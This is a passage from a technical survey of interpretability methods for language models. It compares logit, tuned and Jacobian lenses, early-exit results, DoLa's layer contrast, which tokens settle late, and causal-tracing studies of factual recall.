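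Yom Din and colleagues also checked by hand whether BERT's top five tokens at each layer fitted the sentence grammatically. The tokens fitted 85.4 per cent of the time with the regression and 52.8 per cent of the time when the unchanged vectors were read directly. In one example, the missing word came at the end of a statement that a man had shoulder surgery in a certain month or year. At layer 12 of 24, the top tokens included "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors" with the direct readout, and 2009, 2008 and 2010 with the regression. At the final layer they included September, November and December. The regression suggests that the model already represented the missing word as a date at layer 12, and that later layers changed the year to a month. A reader who saw only the direct readout would conclude that layer 12 held no information about a date.

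### What a different lens does to "appears late"

In *Darkness Visible* (2026), Peter Balogh ran both lenses on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh's figures below are the percentage of positions where the top token was correct. The paper lists the embedding separately and numbers the transformer layers from 0.

| Read after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
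| Embedding | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Layer 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Layer 3 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| Layer 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| Layer 7 | 17.0 | 24.6 |
| Layer 8 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Layer 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| Layer 10 | 34.4 | 37.3 |
| Layer 11 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The logit lens and the tuned lens agree at layer 11 because the tuned lens has nothing left to translate there. Their shared accuracy of 39 per cent implies that Balogh scored them against the real next word, since scoring against the model's own choice would give 100 per cent. At layer 0 the tuned lens is right three times as often as the logit lens. But the two accuracy curves have much the same shape, with the steepest gains between layers 6 and 9, and the tuned lens reaches half the final accuracy only about one layer sooner. In this model, the logit lens badly understates what the lower layers hold but is roughly right about where most of the improvement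 happens.

The difference between the logit lens and the tuned lens can be much larger. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, gave a 12-layer model the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, up to the point where "worst" should follow, and used both lenses to read what each layer wrote into the residual stream. With the logit lens, words related to the answer appeared only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, they appeared about six layers earlier. "Worst" was among the top tokens of an MLP's output at layer 3, and "opposite" was the top token at layer 5.

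This is one famous sentence in a model that Oskin built from unusual components to make it easier to interpret. His comparison also favours the tuned lens, because he read all the logit-lens outputs at the final position but took the tuned-lens readings from whichever position looked most relevant. Position doesn't explain the two MLP readings, which did come from the final position. Still, "worst" at layer 3 appeared in a short list with "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration", and a reader who didn't know the answer might not have picked it out. His average over the stack is better evidence than the example. A learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

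Given these results, "the answer appears at layer 9" means only that, by layer 9, the vector held enough information for that lens to produce the answer. The same information may have been present at layer 8 in another format. A successful reading at an early layer can therefore overturn a claim that the information arrives late, but a failed one may only reflect a poor lens. Chuang and colleagues used the untranslated readout when they found that LLaMA-7B's predictions for a Nobel laureate's name kept changing up to the highest layers. Those changes could have been the model retrieving the name, or converting it into a form that the unembedding can read.

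A trained lens doesn't always make a difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in a study of yes-or-no questions and found no sign that this significantly affected its results, though the check used 100 prompts and a single training run. *LatentLens* (2026) tried both on visual tokens, the positions where a language model receives pieces of an image. It tested four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings in one pairing, by at most 1.8 points, and lowered it in the other three. This may be because the lens learns to match the next-token prediction, which doesn't have to describe the image.

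### Whether a trained lens reads the answer or supplies it

Barez and colleagues object that a lens trained to match the model's final output may hide the intermediate steps. Because the lens maps layer $\ell$ directly to the final output, it might do some of the computation that the model does in later layers.

Suppose that at layer 3 the vector at the final position contains a part for "Washington" and a part for "capital", and that the model hasn't yet combined them. From its training text, the lens may have learned to add 2 nats to every capital city when "capital" is present, and to add 2 nats to Seattle and 1 to Olympia when "Washington" is present. Olympia then gets 3 nats in total, and Seattle and Paris get 2 each. The lens ranks Olympia first, although no layer has retrieved the answer. A linear map can't compute anything that depends on how its inputs interact, but adding up associations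 is often enough to get a factual question right.

Belrose and colleagues reply to a related worry by pointing out that the lens is trained to match the model's output, not the true next word. This keeps the lens from learning anything about the next word that the model's output doesn't reflect. But the lens can still produce at layer 3 a prediction that the model itself computes only at layer 20, and doing so lowers its training loss.

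Their causal checks don't settle this either. In the Olympia case, removing the "Washington" direction would change the lens's output and the model's output in similar ways, because both depend on it. The lens would pass the check even though it had combined the two parts itself.

They also give a reason for caution in an appendix. They scored the coherence of token lists read off a model's weights and off randomly shuffled versions of those weights. For the output weights of a small Pythia model's MLPs, switching from the logit lens to the tuned lens raised the score from 0.080 to 0.163 for the real weights and from 0.069 to 0.153 for the shuffled ones. Nearly all the apparent gain in coherence therefore came from the lens. The test concerns weights, not the residual stream, but it shows why tuned-lens readings need to be compared with readings of something known to be meaningless.

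Balogh's figures allow a rough comparison of this kind. At the embedding, the vector encodes only the current token and its position, so the tuned lens can score above zero there only by using what usually follows that token. Its accuracy is 3.5 per cent there and 19.0 per cent at layer 6, so most of the accuracy in the middle of the network depends on something the layers have computed. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 19 per cent comes from predictions the model had already formed, because a vector with more information also gives the lens more associations to combine.

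A lens is also unlikely to learn many obscure facts, because it trains on about 65 million tokens, a small fraction of the model's training data. If it reads a little-known answer from an early layer, that answer was probably already in the layer's vector. A narrower map would leave even less room for the lens to supply facts of its own. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) passes the vector through a bottleneck one hundredth of its width (16 numbers for a vector of 1,600), though its purpose is to save parameters.

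The tuned lens's intermediate readings can contain information that the model's final logits for the same tokens lack, so the lens doesn't simply reproduce the final answer at every layer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models whether a picture contained a certain object and followed the tuned-lens logits for "yes" and "no" from layer to layer. Using only these logits, simple classifiers could recover much about the image that the question hadn't asked about. The model's final logits for "yes" and "no" revealed mainly what could change the answer, such as added noise.

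A lens may recover information the model doesn't use. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the vector and running the remaining layers. *MicroLens* (2026) provides a viewer where a researcher can read the vector at any layer and position through two lenses, edit it, and see how the output changes. In the Olympia case, the researcher would replace whatever the lens decodes as "Olympia" at layer 3 with what it decodes as "Spokane" and check whether the model answers Spokane. That answer would be good evidence only if the swap left "Washington" and "capital" unchanged.

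Neither lens can read some of what layers write. In Oskin's model, the logit lens could match 38.7 per cent of the MLP units he examined to a recognisable category of words. Allowing a tuned reading as well raised the share to 65.3 per cent, which leaves about a third unreadable by either lens. In the final layer, only about 10 per cent were readable. The learned map there is close to the identity, so a difference in format can't explain the low share. Oskin describes these units as making fine adjustments spread over many tokens, which a list of top words from either lens would miss.

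### Early exit in recent models

A model can save time by stopping at a middle layer that already gives the right token, a technique called early exit. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each layer's output resembles the final layer's in recent models, comparing the vectors, the logits and the sets of ten most probable tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the resemblance rises early and smoothly. In Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models, it stays low through most of the layers and rises steeply near the end.

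They then estimated the most layers that early exit could skip. For each token, they compared each layer's logits with the final logits, which a working system couldn't know in advance, and stopped at the first layer where the similarity passed a threshold. They set the threshold to skip as many layers as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy within 5 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.69 per cent of its layers, or 1.5 of 32 for the average token. Llama 3 8B could skip 0.18 per cent, or about one layer every 17 tokens, and Qwen2-7B could skip none. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, Llama 2 7B could skip 2.13 per cent and Llama 3 8B could skip 0.04 per cent.

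Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models are less redundant and that their critical decisions occur in the final layers. The researchers found the same tendency within single models. In Pythia 12B, the middle layers came to resemble the last layer less as training went on, and in Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning delayed logit agreement.

The trend across generations isn't uniform. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the newer models, could skip the most, 7.26 per cent on MMLU. It did so despite being a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Wei and colleagues describe that design as generally less suited to early exit. Qwen3-8B scored almost the same as the older Llama 2 7B on their overall measure of suitability.

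Wei and colleagues' interpretation is also open to doubt, because they read every layer with the model's own output head and no trained translation. Low agreement could mean that recent models form their predictions later, or that they use a more distinctive format in their middle layers. Comparing the vectors directly doesn't help, since two vectors can hold the same information and point in different directions. In some layers of Qwen2-7B, the early logits were negatively related to the final ones, while the top tokens began to overlap in later layers. Wei and colleagues attribute this to late recalibration, but a format mismatch could also produce it. They acknowledge that extra trained prediction heads can make early exit work better, as one would expect if earlier layers already hold some of the information. Running a tuned lens on the same models would help distinguish the two explanations.

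DoLa uses the raw readout. Whatever the cause, the early distribution it subtracts in a recent model is likely to have less in common with the final distribution than it did in the older Llama models. *PruneCD* measured this overlap directly.

### Lenses built from the model's own derivatives

One alternative avoids training a lens to imitate the output. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and here it records how much each number in the final vector changes when one slightly changes each number in an early vector. The researchers compute it for many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average:

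$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

The average covers the effect of position $t$ on itself and all later positions. The lens decodes the vector as $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(J_\ell h_\ell))$. If $J_\ell$ were the identity, this would be the logit lens.

This procedure is not optimized to match the final prediction, so it is less open to the objection that it supplies the answer itself. Barez and colleagues cite the Anthropic work as evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation even more than the logit lens does. But an average derivative measures a vector's typical effect across many texts, which may differ from its effect in the text at hand. The formula also has no offset, so unlike the tuned lens, it does not correct for what the skipped layers add on average.

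Unlike the other two, the Jacobian lens identifies words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce now or at any later point. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the middle layers gave words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", most of which the model was not about to write. The readout switched to the next token only in the last few layers. The middle-layer readouts help show what the model is processing, but they wouldn't be a suitable early distribution for DoLa to subtract, because DoLa needs plausible candidates for the next token.

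Related methods use the model itself to interpret its internal vectors. Patchscopes, as *MicroLens* describes it, involves inserting a vector into a different prompt and reading what the model then generates. For visual tokens, *LatentLens* proposes a method that produced far more interpretable readings than either the logit lens or the tuned lens in all the models tested.

The Jacobian lens gives noisy and largely uninterpretable results in roughly the first third of a model. We can't determine from the readout alone whether those layers contain little that words could express or contain such information in a form that an average derivative misses. If the lens gives similar results on LLaMA-7B, six of the eight early layers that DoLa chooses from on most benchmarks are in that region.

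## Which tokens change late, and which settle early

Layer-by-layer readings are more trustworthy as comparisons than as absolute measurements. If the same lens shows the prediction for "the" settling fifteen layers before that for "Soyinka", the lens's poor translation of early vectors may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Researchers who make such comparisons agree that names, nouns and numbers tend to settle later than articles, prepositions and punctuation. The reason is less clear, because names that supply a fact are usually also rare and hard to predict.

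### Names in news sentences

After their Nobel Prize example, Chuang and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on the validation set of CoNLL-2003, about 3,250 news sentences with the names marked. For each token, they recorded which even-numbered layer's distribution had the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final layer's. DoLa would choose this layer if every even layer were a candidate.

| Most divergent layer | Tokens in names (%) | Other tokens (%) |
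|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 35.56 | 75.55 |
| 2 to 20 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 22 to 28 | 32.2 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 25.40 | 12.98 |

The most divergent layer was between 22 and 30 for about 58 per cent of name tokens and 22 per cent of the others. Chuang and colleagues think this supports what they saw in the Nobel Prize example.

The gap is large, but the measure is odd. When layer 30 is the most divergent, its readout is further from the final prediction than the readout of the bare embedding is, even though layer 30 is only two layers before the end. A nearly flat distribution and a confident guess at another word both come close to the maximum divergence, so a tiny difference can decide which layer counts as the most divergent. The count therefore doesn't show how much probability moved in the late layers, or whether it moved towards the right name.

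Chuang and colleagues point out another problem with their method. They used teacher forcing, feeding the model the human-written sentence and labelling each prediction by the word that really came next. After "The minister met", LLaMA may have been predicting "with" when the next word was "Clinton", and the study would count this as a prediction of a name. They suggest labelling the model's own output by hand, which would be more accurate but more expensive.

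Even hand-labelled names, however, would often not test whether a model recalls facts. Many of the name tokens in CoNLL-2003 come from news, such as whom a minister met last Tuesday. A model can't recall these names from training on older text, so it has to guess them from context. The comparison group also contains every comma and "the". The study doesn't compare the names with equally rare ordinary nouns, which would show whether names are special.

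### Common words as early guesses

Gupta and colleagues tested the word-frequency explanation on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut Wikipedia passages at random points, had each model predict the next token, and used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked token at every layer. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text. In Pythia-6.9B, these tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top predictions at the first layer and about a third at the last. Over the same layers, the share of tokens outside the thousand most common rose from about 10 per cent to roughly 40 per cent.

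Most early predictions changed by the final layer. The final layer's top token differed from the first layer's about 80 per cent of the time when the first layer's was one of the ten most common tokens, and almost always when it was outside the hundred most common. Gupta and colleagues call this process "guess-then-refine".

A tuned lens could produce the same pattern even if the model made no prediction. If the lens could extract nothing useful from an early vector, it would minimise its training loss by learning an offset that reproduces the model's average output, and the most common token would then rank first after every passage. Gupta and colleagues tested for this bias by retraining the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, so the result doesn't depend on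 heavy training on that one word. But the lens still trained at full weight on similar words such as "a", and what it learned from them may have carried over to "the". They also showed that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer. This is weaker evidence, because training pushes the lens towards this match. It seems safe to conclude that the earliest vectors contain little information about the next word that a linear map can use. It is harder to establish whether the model itself predicts "the" at that stage.

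The logit lens gave the opposite result, with tokens outside the thousand most common dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early vectors and to the large size of the group. In a vocabulary of 32,000, a token picked at random has a 97 per cent chance of belonging to this group.

The frequency explanation may describe the model correctly but not DoLa, because DoLa subtracts the logit-lens distribution. If the early logit-lens distribution mostly favours arbitrary rare tokens, subtracting it does not systematically penalise common words. The subtraction would then change little, as in the uniform case, or add errors, as in the misreading case. At higher candidate layers, where the two lenses agree better, DoLa's subtraction may still penalise common words.

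### Which words need the most layers

Gupta and colleagues also grouped tokens by part of speech, using 100,000 passages per model. When Pythia-6.9B or Llama3-8B ended up predicting a determiner, such as "the" or "this", that token first reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it at around layer 20. The order was the same when they measured the layer from which a token stayed at the top rank.

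This ordering partly follows from the frequency result. If the lens ranks "the" first at layer 5 after most passages, its layer 5 prediction will usually match the final one when the final prediction is "the", even if the vector holds no information about that passage. Early matches on function words are poor evidence that the model has already computed those predictions from the passage.

Facts that take several tokens provide a better comparison. Gupta and colleagues used factual questions from MQuAKE that the model answered correctly. For "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the answer might be "New York City", with one token per word. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer reached the top rank at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Single-token answers appeared at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B.

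All three tokens belong to the same fact, but they appear up to 15 layers apart. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict. The layer at which a token appears seems to depend more on how hard it is to predict from the preceding text than on whether it is part of a fact. In Chuang and colleagues' example, "Nobel Prize", which was copied from the question, also settled early although it is a name.

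*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses the same Jensen–Shannon divergence as DoLa to find the layer at which a token's distribution becomes close enough to the final one. It counts tokens that settle past a set fraction of the model's layers as "deep-thinking" tokens, and uses their share of a text to measure the model's reasoning effort. Chuang and colleagues infer factual knowledge from nearly the same quantity, but this paper treats it as a sign of difficulty. A hard step in a calculation would qualify, even though it doesn't require the model to recall any facts about the world.

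In recent models, late settling is too common to be specific to facts. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) reports that the share of generated tokens that settle in the top quarter of the layers ranges from 33 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 per cent in gpt-oss-20B, and exceeds half in five of six models. In gpt-oss-20B, half of all tokens settle in the last 13 per cent of the layers. Most words in a text are not names, dates or numbers, so a model in which 85 per cent of tokens settle late must be changing its predictions late for ordinary words too.

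These shares depend heavily on what counts as settled. Wei and colleagues' early-exit tests ranked similar models in nearly the reverse order, with gpt-oss-20b able to skip the most layers and Llama 3 8B almost none. Those tests allowed some loss of accuracy, whereas a settling measure records when the readout comes close to the final prediction. Anyone claiming that one model "decides later" than another needs to specify the criterion as well as the lens.

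### Options first, then a choice

Multiple-choice tasks let researchers separate the form of an answer from its content. Gupta and colleagues gave models four worked examples followed by a new question, and used the tuned lens to track the possible answers through the layers. These answers were the letters A to D in MMLU, and "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task.

The valid options moved into the top ranks in the first half of the model and stayed there in the second half, while the order among them changed. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's top letter kept changing, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

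The researchers checked this without a lens by taking the vector at the final position of a sentiment question and inserting it at the same layer in the run on an MMLU question. When they inserted it in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter. When they inserted it beyond a certain depth, the model answered "positive" or "negative", although the prompt asked for a letter. The tuned lens had predicted this depth well in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" and lower-case letters stayed among the top tokens and delayed the point at which the lens showed only valid options.

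So in these tasks, the model has chosen the form of the answer by about the middle of the stack, which counts against a simple version of the idea that late layers mainly choose the output form. The result doesn't much support the factual explanation either, because the sentiment task shows the same two stages. A film review's sentiment is in the prompt, so the model has no stored fact to add when it chooses between "positive" and "negative" in the late layers. The patching experiment also doesn't show when the model picks the right option, because Gupta and colleagues counted which kind of answer the model gave, and "positive" counted even if it was wrong for the review.

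### Right and wrong answers rise together

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) compares true answers with false ones on TruthfulQA. It uses the logit lens to measure the average probability, at every layer, of tokens in correct answers, tokens in incorrect answers, and the top-ranked token. In most models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect tokens stayed near zero through much of the model, then began to rise at the same layer. OLMo, whose developers released its intermediate versions, showed this pattern after only 100 billion tokens of training.

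Gemma 2 9B behaved differently, and its top token had a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that this may be because Google trained it to imitate a larger model. Another possible cause is Gemma 2's tied embeddings, which may make the logit lens return the input token.

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that a contrast with early layers is relatively uninformative. Their curves make this plausible but don't prove it, because the contrast depends on ratios. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.0001 before the rise, the incorrect one has 0.001, and both end at 0.2. On a plot of probabilities, both curves would appear to start at zero and rise together, but the layer contrast is 7.6 for the correct token and 5.3 for the incorrect one. A plot of log-probabilities would show whether such differences exist. Their replication of DoLa, which brought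 little or no gain in most models, is more direct evidence for their conclusion.

*Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, by tracking token probabilities while it described images. At around layer 20, the probabilities of the token it eventually chose and of that token's rivals all jumped. The chosen token gained its lead only after this jump. If text models behave the same way, a contrast with a layer below the jump mainly picks out the plausible candidates, and only a contrast with a layer just above it could isolate the choice among them.

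Wu, Shen and colleagues observed the same thing but drew the opposite conclusion in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025). They examined a sentence about Sun Yat-sen and the Chinese Revolution that LLaMA-2-7B generated. At the position where the model produced "Sun", the candidates "Li", "Ma", "Lin", "Dr", "Sun" and "Chen" rose sharply from low values in the higher layers, while others rose more gently. They call the tokens that rose sharply factuality tokens and propose to favour them. But only "Sun" is the right name, and "Dr" is a title. The example suggests that late layers promote tokens that could begin a person's name here, whether or not they are correct.

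Their measure has the same limitation. For each candidate token $v$, Wu and colleagues divide its probability $P_l(v)$ at each of a set of higher layers by the sum over those layers:

$$q_l(v) = \frac{P_l(v)}{\sum_i P_i(v)}.$$

They then compute the entropy of these shares across layers. A token whose probability is concentrated in a few layers has low entropy, and their decoding method raises its score. If one token has a probability of 0.2 in all four layers and another has probabilities of 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, their entropies are 1.39 and 0.25 nats. At the method's lowest setting for open-ended text, the second token's score rises by a factor of about three relative to the first's. A false name with the same probabilities would get the same increase. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear definition of a factual token. They also found that candidates with a high final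 probability usually have low cross-layer entropy, so the measure partly repeats information already in the final layer's probabilities.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses a signal from a span of MLP layers selected as most involved in factual generation. In three models, this signal was high for answers, names and numbers and close to zero for function words, much like the late changes in DoLa's example. But hallucinated tokens, which state something false, had abnormal spikes more often than other tokens, so a high value can accompany a false statement as well as a true one.

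These observations support only the claim that late change is more common for content words than for function words, and for tokens that are hard to predict than for easy ones. Facts usually consist of content words that are hard to predict, so late change will often coincide with facts. It will also often coincide with errors, since a model that names the wrong city is also producing a rare content word that is hard to predict. Late change could indicate truth only if it differed between right and wrong answers of the same kind.

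### A comparison that would separate truth from difficulty

A suitable experiment would compare true and false answers that are equally common and equally typical for the question. One way to achieve this is to ask two questions about the same place and let the answers exchange roles. Olympia is right for the capital of Washington State and wrong for its largest city, and Seattle is the reverse. At each layer $\ell$, one can compute

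$$G_\ell = \log\frac{q_\ell(\text{Olympia}\mid\text{capital})}{q_\ell(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{capital})} - \log\frac{q_\ell(\text{Olympia}\mid\text{largest city})}{q_\ell(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{largest city})}.$$

A general preference for the word "Seattle" affects both terms equally and cancels out, as do the tendency to mention Seattle near "Washington" and any fixed error that the lens makes about either word. $G$ therefore measures the effect of the question. In the invented example with two questions about Washington, $G$ is 0.98 at the final layer, although the model gets the capital question wrong.

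If late layers add the fact, $G$ should stay near zero until those layers, even under a trained lens. If they only raise confidence, $G$ should turn positive in the middle layers and then grow in step with the gaps between other tokens. Researchers would need to test many such pairs, and even then a trained lens could supply some of the answer itself.

A test of DoLa's scoring rule should also match the final probabilities of the true and false answers to each question, so that rising confidence alone can't favour the true answer.

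None of the studies above made this comparison, but Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) made a similar one in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*. They prompted Llama2-7B-chat for the same facts in different wordings and kept the facts it got right in one wording and wrong in another. The correct answers showed that the model had stored these facts, so missing knowledge alone could not explain the wrong answers.

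In this experiment, whether wrong answers appeared before or after right ones depended on the lens. With the tuned lens, right answers mostly appeared around layer 20 of 32, and wrong ones appeared earlier. With the logit lens, which DoLa uses, wrong answers became readable only in the last two layers, later than right ones.

When the model failed, the right answer usually had not emerged at any layer. For each type of fact, Jiang and colleagues chose the intermediate layer where the right answer ranked first most often. At that layer, it ranked first for an average of 78 per cent of the successful prompts and 31 per cent of the failing ones. In some failures, the right answer rose in the middle layers and later layers then suppressed it. Contrasting the final layer with those middle layers would penalise the right answer further, because its probability drops from the middle-layer readout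 to the final one.

A classifier given only the curve of the output token's probability across layers detected wrong answers with 88 per cent accuracy. This is the best evidence here that the way a token's probability changes across layers is related to whether the answer is correct. But the right and wrong outputs were often different kinds of words. Asked for Isaac Barrow's field, the model answered "mathematics" to one wording and "not clear from the provided biographical information" to another. The second answer starts with "not", and very common words like this appear early in the tuned lens's predictions whether or not the answer is correct. In a sample of about 200 errors, only slightly more than half named a wrong entity. The rest were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise the start of an evasive reply.

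Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, controlled for the kind of word. They tested 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on 500 questions each from PopQA, which covers well-known and obscure subjects. Each prompt included three worked examples so that the models would begin with the answer itself. They counted an answer as readable if, at its best layer between 40 and 90 per cent of the depth, its first token scored higher than those of up to eight wrong answers to the same kind of question. For a question about a birthplace, the wrong answers would be other people's birthplaces. They applied this test using the logit lens, a trained linear map and a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also trained a control probe on random labels to see how well a probe could do without real information.

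All three methods recovered the right answer in a substantial fraction of the cases where the model's final layer ranked another token first. In those cases, the model's middle or fairly late layers already distinguished the true answer from false ones of the same type. The final logits favoured common words, but this was seldom the whole problem. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction in the final vector that tracks word frequency, the model's choice sometimes changed, but the right answer rarely ranked first.

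Common software returns the last layer's vector already normalised, and in an earlier version of their work, Ruscio and Thompson mistakenly normalised it again. The top token calculated from this vector matched the model's own in only 16 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96 to 100 per cent after the correction. In a layer-by-layer study, the same error could make the model's predictions appear to change at the final layer when they had not.

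## Where causal experiments place factual recall

Ruscio and Thompson could tell true answers from false ones using the middle layers. Causal experiments test whether the model uses such information by changing a vector and running the remaining layers. Most of these experiments place the decisive step in factual recall in the lower or middle layers, at the subject's tokens. DoLa compares layers only at the final position, where the answer appears in later layers.

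### Causal tracing on one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on the same prompt. One of the paper's prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

In the clean run, the researchers save the vector at every layer and every token position. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle. The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the last run, they keep the noise but overwrite one vector, at one layer and one position, with its saved clean version. The remaining layers then run as usual. The indirect effect of the vector at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ is the amount of probability it brings back:

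$$\mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{restored at } i,\ell}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Repeating the last run for every layer and position produces a map of which vectors can rescue the answer.

Restoring the final position's vector after the last layer always recovers the answer completely, because the prediction depends only on that vector, so a strong effect there is not evidence that the last layers store anything. An effect at the word "Needle" in a very low layer is also ambiguous, because the clean vector there may contain only the identity of the landmark, which the layers above then use to look up the city.

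### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, could complete correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the run corrupted with noise. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token recovered the most at layer 15, an average of 8.7 percentage points, or nearly half of what the noise had removed.

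To find out which part of a layer was responsible, the researchers restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single module's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLPs raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, with the peak centred on layer 17, while restoring attention raised it by 1.6. At the final position, attention mattered more. Restoring it had the largest effect around layer 32, where it raised the answer's probability by about 8 points to 16.5 per cent.

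To address the ambiguity about low layers, the researchers again restored clean vectors at the subject, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. So the low-layer vectors identify the Space Needle but depend on the MLPs above them to retrieve Seattle, and this retrieval is complete by the higher layers. Holding attention at its corrupted values did not produce this difference between low and high layers.

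From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recognise a subject and add its properties to the vector at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the final position.

The experiments support the first half of this account, but they are weaker at ruling out alternatives to the second half. The noise affects only the subject, so tracing finds only components that depend on the subject. A component that processes "is in downtown" works normally in the corrupted run, so restoring it can't improve the prediction. The researchers also froze MLPs at the subject token but not at the final position, so they would have missed a late MLP that finished the answer there.

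The last subject token isn't always decisive. When the prompt was about who made Windows Media Player, the important token was "Windows". When it was about where Madame de Montesson died, the important token was "Madame", which suggests that the model was guessing from the French title and had no stored fact about her. Causal tracing finds what the output depends on, but it doesn't distinguish a recalled fact from a good guess.

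### How the answer reaches the final position

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model gets from the subject to the answer. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) on about 1,200 prompts each, using only prompts that the model completed correctly.

Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking it shows at which layers the transfer happens. A method called attention knockout stops the final position from attending to a chosen set of earlier positions over several consecutive layers. It sets the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero after the softmax. The experiments blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

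Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information about what kind of answer the sentence needs before it receives information about the subject. The subject's last token mattered most, and the prediction usually stayed the same when the final position could attend to that token but not to the rest of the name.

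Some of the 60 per cent drop comes from these models' heavy dependence on the first token of any text. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first token intact, blocking attention to the subject caused a drop of up to 40 per cent, at the same depth.

They then examined what the subject's vector contains by the time of the transfer. Using the logit lens, they took the top 50 tokens at the last subject position and measured what share of them, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50 per cent by the upper layers, compared with 4.1 per cent for the average of the subject's token embeddings before the first layer. In GPT-2 XL at layer 40, the tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

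The early MLPs produced most of this enrichment. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP outputs at the subject cut the share at layer 40 by about 88 per cent on average, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way cut it by less than 30 per cent. The logit lens's poor translation of early vectors can't explain this gap, because both readings come from layer 40.

Finally, they looked at what attention writes to the final position. They multiplied each attention output by the embedding matrix, which GPT-2 also uses to produce its logits, and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, it was for at least one attention layer on 68.2 per cent of prompts. This share fell to 30.2 per cent when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5 per cent when they blocked attention to the other words. It also fell, by up to half, when they gave attention the subject's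 vectors from early layers, before enrichment.

So attention needs an enriched subject vector, but it does more than pass on that vector's top prediction. When attention wrote the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject vector was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens, so attention raised it above hundreds of higher-ranked tokens.

Word order makes some selection of this kind unavoidable. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model processes "Needle" without access to the later words, so the vector there can't depend on whether the sentence will end with a city, an architect or a height. It can at best hold several properties, and the model has to select the city at a later position. In "The capital of Washington State is", the relation comes first, so the subject's vector can already depend on it. Geva and colleagues found that subject information moved to the final position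 at the same depth in both kinds of sentence.

### Retrieval and readability

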